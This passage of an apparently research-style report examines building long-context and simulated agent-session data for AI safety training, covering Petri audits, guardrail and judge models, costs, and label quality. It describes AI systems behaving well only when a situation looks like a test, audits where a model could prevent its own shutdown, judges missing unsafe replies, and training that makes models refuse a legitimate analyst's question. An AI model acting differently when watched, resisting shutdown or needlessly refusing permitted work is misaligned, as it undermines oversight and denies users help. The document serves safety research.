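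Wang and colleagues also used the chunk-and-summarize procedure to solve 128,000-token tasks. It scored higher than reading the whole text on two sets of questions (89 to 80 and 59 to 47), but lower on a task that required following a chain of values through the text (25 to 58). Because the procedure can lose such chains, it would probably write wrong responses to requests that are harmful only in combination with several earlier facts. It may also discard a harmful passage as irrelevant to the instruction, unless the developer tells the summarizing model to keep anything that bears on whether to answer.

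### Simulating conversations and agent sessions

For conversations and agent sessions, developers can have models play every role. Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a scenario about a paragraph long. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model invents a user, writes a system prompt and talks to the model under test for up to 30 turns by default. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript. Although Petri is meant for testing, a developer could cut a transcript just before a bad reply and train a model to give a better reply at that point.

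Xiong and colleagues built their simulation to produce training data. Separate models write the user's instruction, the tools and the grading criteria. Another model carries out the task while a simulator generates the tools' results, so harmful actions do no real damage. A reviewer model rejects sessions that are inconsistent, incomplete or missing the intended risk. The researchers split the remaining sessions at key decisions, and GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each decision as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe.

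A guardrail model trained on the resulting 75,180 examples cut the average attack success rate across four agent safety tests from 40 percent with no guardrail to 7 percent, without reducing performance on harmless tasks. This is direct evidence that simulated sessions can improve safety, although it doesn't show that training the agent itself on them would work as well.

Simulations can go wrong in ways that get worse with length. One is echoing, in which the model playing the user starts to talk like the assistant, or the reverse. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on the pair of models, when each model received the history in the ordinary format. When they relabelled every message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to speak, human checkers found no echoing.

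Simulated users may also become too agreeable. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) warns that simulated patients could drift toward the underlying model's usual manner over long interactions. A long example about a patient in crisis would then no longer contain the intended danger. A developer can test for this by having experts check the simulator instead of every transcript. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated them more authentic than patients simulated with other methods.

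In agent sessions, a simulator's output may be inconsistent about which files exist or contradict an earlier result. *ISE* (2026) avoids this by running every tool call on a live operating system, so the session contains real error messages and files. Running the calls on a live system is harder to do safely when the task is meant to go wrong.

Only two of these datasets were made for safety, and both are for guardrail models:

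| Source | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,600 examples | About 27,000 tokens | Capability |
| Wang and colleagues | 69,000 examples | 66,800 tokens on average | Capability |
| *StateForge* (2026) | 1,697 agent tasks | 69 tool calls on average | Capability |
| Luo and Laban | 45,000 conversations | Up to 50 messages | Consistent simulated characters |
| Xiong and colleagues | 75,180 partial sessions | One or more user turns | Training a safety guardrail |
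| *AgentDoG2* (2026) | 1,000 agent sessions | 57,500 tokens on average | Testing safety guardrails |

The sessions in *AgentDoG2* are more than ten times as long as those in the earlier agent safety benchmarks it lists, but they would fill only about 6 percent of a million-token window.

### What the data would cost

The price depends mainly on how much text a model must write or reread. Prefactor's *Cost of evals in production* gives sample prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet. The table applies these prices to 17,000 examples and assumes 500 tokens for each question and response combined. Prefactor's prices for GPT-5.6 Terra, $2 and $12, would lower every figure by between a fifth and a third.

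| Method | 40,900 tokens per example | 1 million tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Write a question and response from a 2,000-token excerpt of an existing document | $230 | $230 |
| Read the whole document, then write a question and response | $2,200 | $51,000 |
| Write everything | $10,400 | $255,000 |
| Simulate a session turn by turn, with cached history | $19,500 | $4.5 million |
| Simulate a session turn by turn, without caching | $80,000 | $42 million |

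At the shorter length, using existing documents is therefore about 5 to 45 times cheaper than generating everything. An excerpt costs no more at a million tokens, but suitable documents are harder to find. Wang and colleagues note that natural texts longer than 128,000 tokens are scarce and cover few subjects.

Simulation costs the most because a model rereads the history at every turn. If each turn adds c tokens, a session of s tokens requires about s²/(2c) input tokens. Sessions in *AgentDoG2* average about 600 tokens per turn, so a million-token session at that rate would have about 1,650 turns and require about 830 million input tokens. The table's figures are based on the assumption that caching cuts the price of rereading by 90 percent. A developer could save more by ending each session with 20 different requests, which would reduce the number of sessions needed to 850 and the cost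 from $4.5 million to about $226,000.

Human checking can cost more than any of this. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about two hours to read 40,900 tokens and 50 hours to read a million. At an assumed $50 an hour, the costs would be:

| Check | 40,900 tokens per example | 1 million tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads all 17,000 examples | $1.7 million | $42.5 million |
| Two people read 350 examples | $72,000 | $1.75 million |
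| Two people spend five minutes on each of 350 examples | $2,900 | $2,900 |

Huang and colleagues had two doctoral students check whether the context matched the question and response in 350 randomly chosen examples. Even if a sample of that size contains no errors, the full set could still have an error rate of nearly 1 percent, or about 146 bad examples. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.77 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They therefore judged the examples consistently, but they could have agreed just as well about a set with many errors.

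In five minutes, a reviewer can compare a request with the passage that is supposed to make it harmful, but can't check whether something else in the context, such as an authorization 300,000 tokens earlier, makes the request legitimate.

### Labels that weaken with length

People can't read every response, so developers rely on models as judges, and those judges may fail on the same long texts as the models being trained. Suppose that 1,700 of 17,000 generated responses are unsafe. A judge that catches 76 percent of them, the average for guardrail models on short inputs in *LongGuard*, would miss about 400. If it caught only 25 percent, as those models did at about 44,000 tokens, it would miss almost 1,300, and training would then teach the model to give those responses.

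Better judges cost more. Lu and colleagues suggest training a specialized long-context judge to make their three-model method cheaper. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest available judge because weaker ones give noisier scores. It adds that the judge's context window must hold both the final conversation and every branch the auditor abandoned. Judges can also raise false alarms. After Luo and Laban fixed echoing, their judge model still reported it in 3 to 24 percent of conversations, although people found none.

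Some labels don't require a judge to read the session. *StateForge* first runs a sequence of tool calls to find a result that an agent can actually reach, then writes a task with that result as its goal. A program compares the final state of the environment with the goal, rewards the required changes and penalizes any others. The check is equally exact after 10 tool calls or 1,000. It was made for capability, but it would also catch an agent that deleted files it had no reason to touch, though not one that lied to the user or read private messages without changing anything.

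### Examples that look like tests

A model that can recognize synthetic examples might learn to behave well only when a situation looks artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The judge model picked it 4.6 percent of the time, which rose to 32.8 percent after the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

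Those resources helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In audits where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never classified the test as real use. A more detailed scenario raised the rate to 15 percent, and real resources raised it only to 19.3 percent. The judge also flagged real conversations with harmful requests as likely tests, so part of the problem is that dangerous situations look like tests even when they aren't. This makes the problem especially hard to fix in safety data.

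Making an example more realistic can also remove what it was supposed to teach. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), rewritten scenarios and a filter for implausible behaviour produced a median 47 percent drop in signs that Claude models recognized a test. The changes often moved the opportunity to misbehave later in the session and surrounded it with mundane material. Some models then missed the opportunity and behaved well by accident. A developer who kept such a session as a good example would reward the model for overlooking what it should notice.

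### One-sided data

Every example in Huang and colleagues' training set ends in a safe response, and a model can learn from such data to refuse whenever a long context mentions something dangerous. In one of their test questions, a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques and tools, with a long text on cybercrime as context. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chose answers that named well-known types of attack and widely used security software. After training, both chose a refusal. The researchers present this as an improvement, though a real analyst would probably consider the refusal needless.

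Harmless counterparts would reduce this risk, and they cost little because they can reuse the same contexts. Generating one from a short excerpt for each of the 17,000 examples would cost another $230 at the prices above. Xiong and colleagues labelled 45 percent of their examples safe (34,100 of 75,180), so their guardrail was also trained to let harmless sessions continue.
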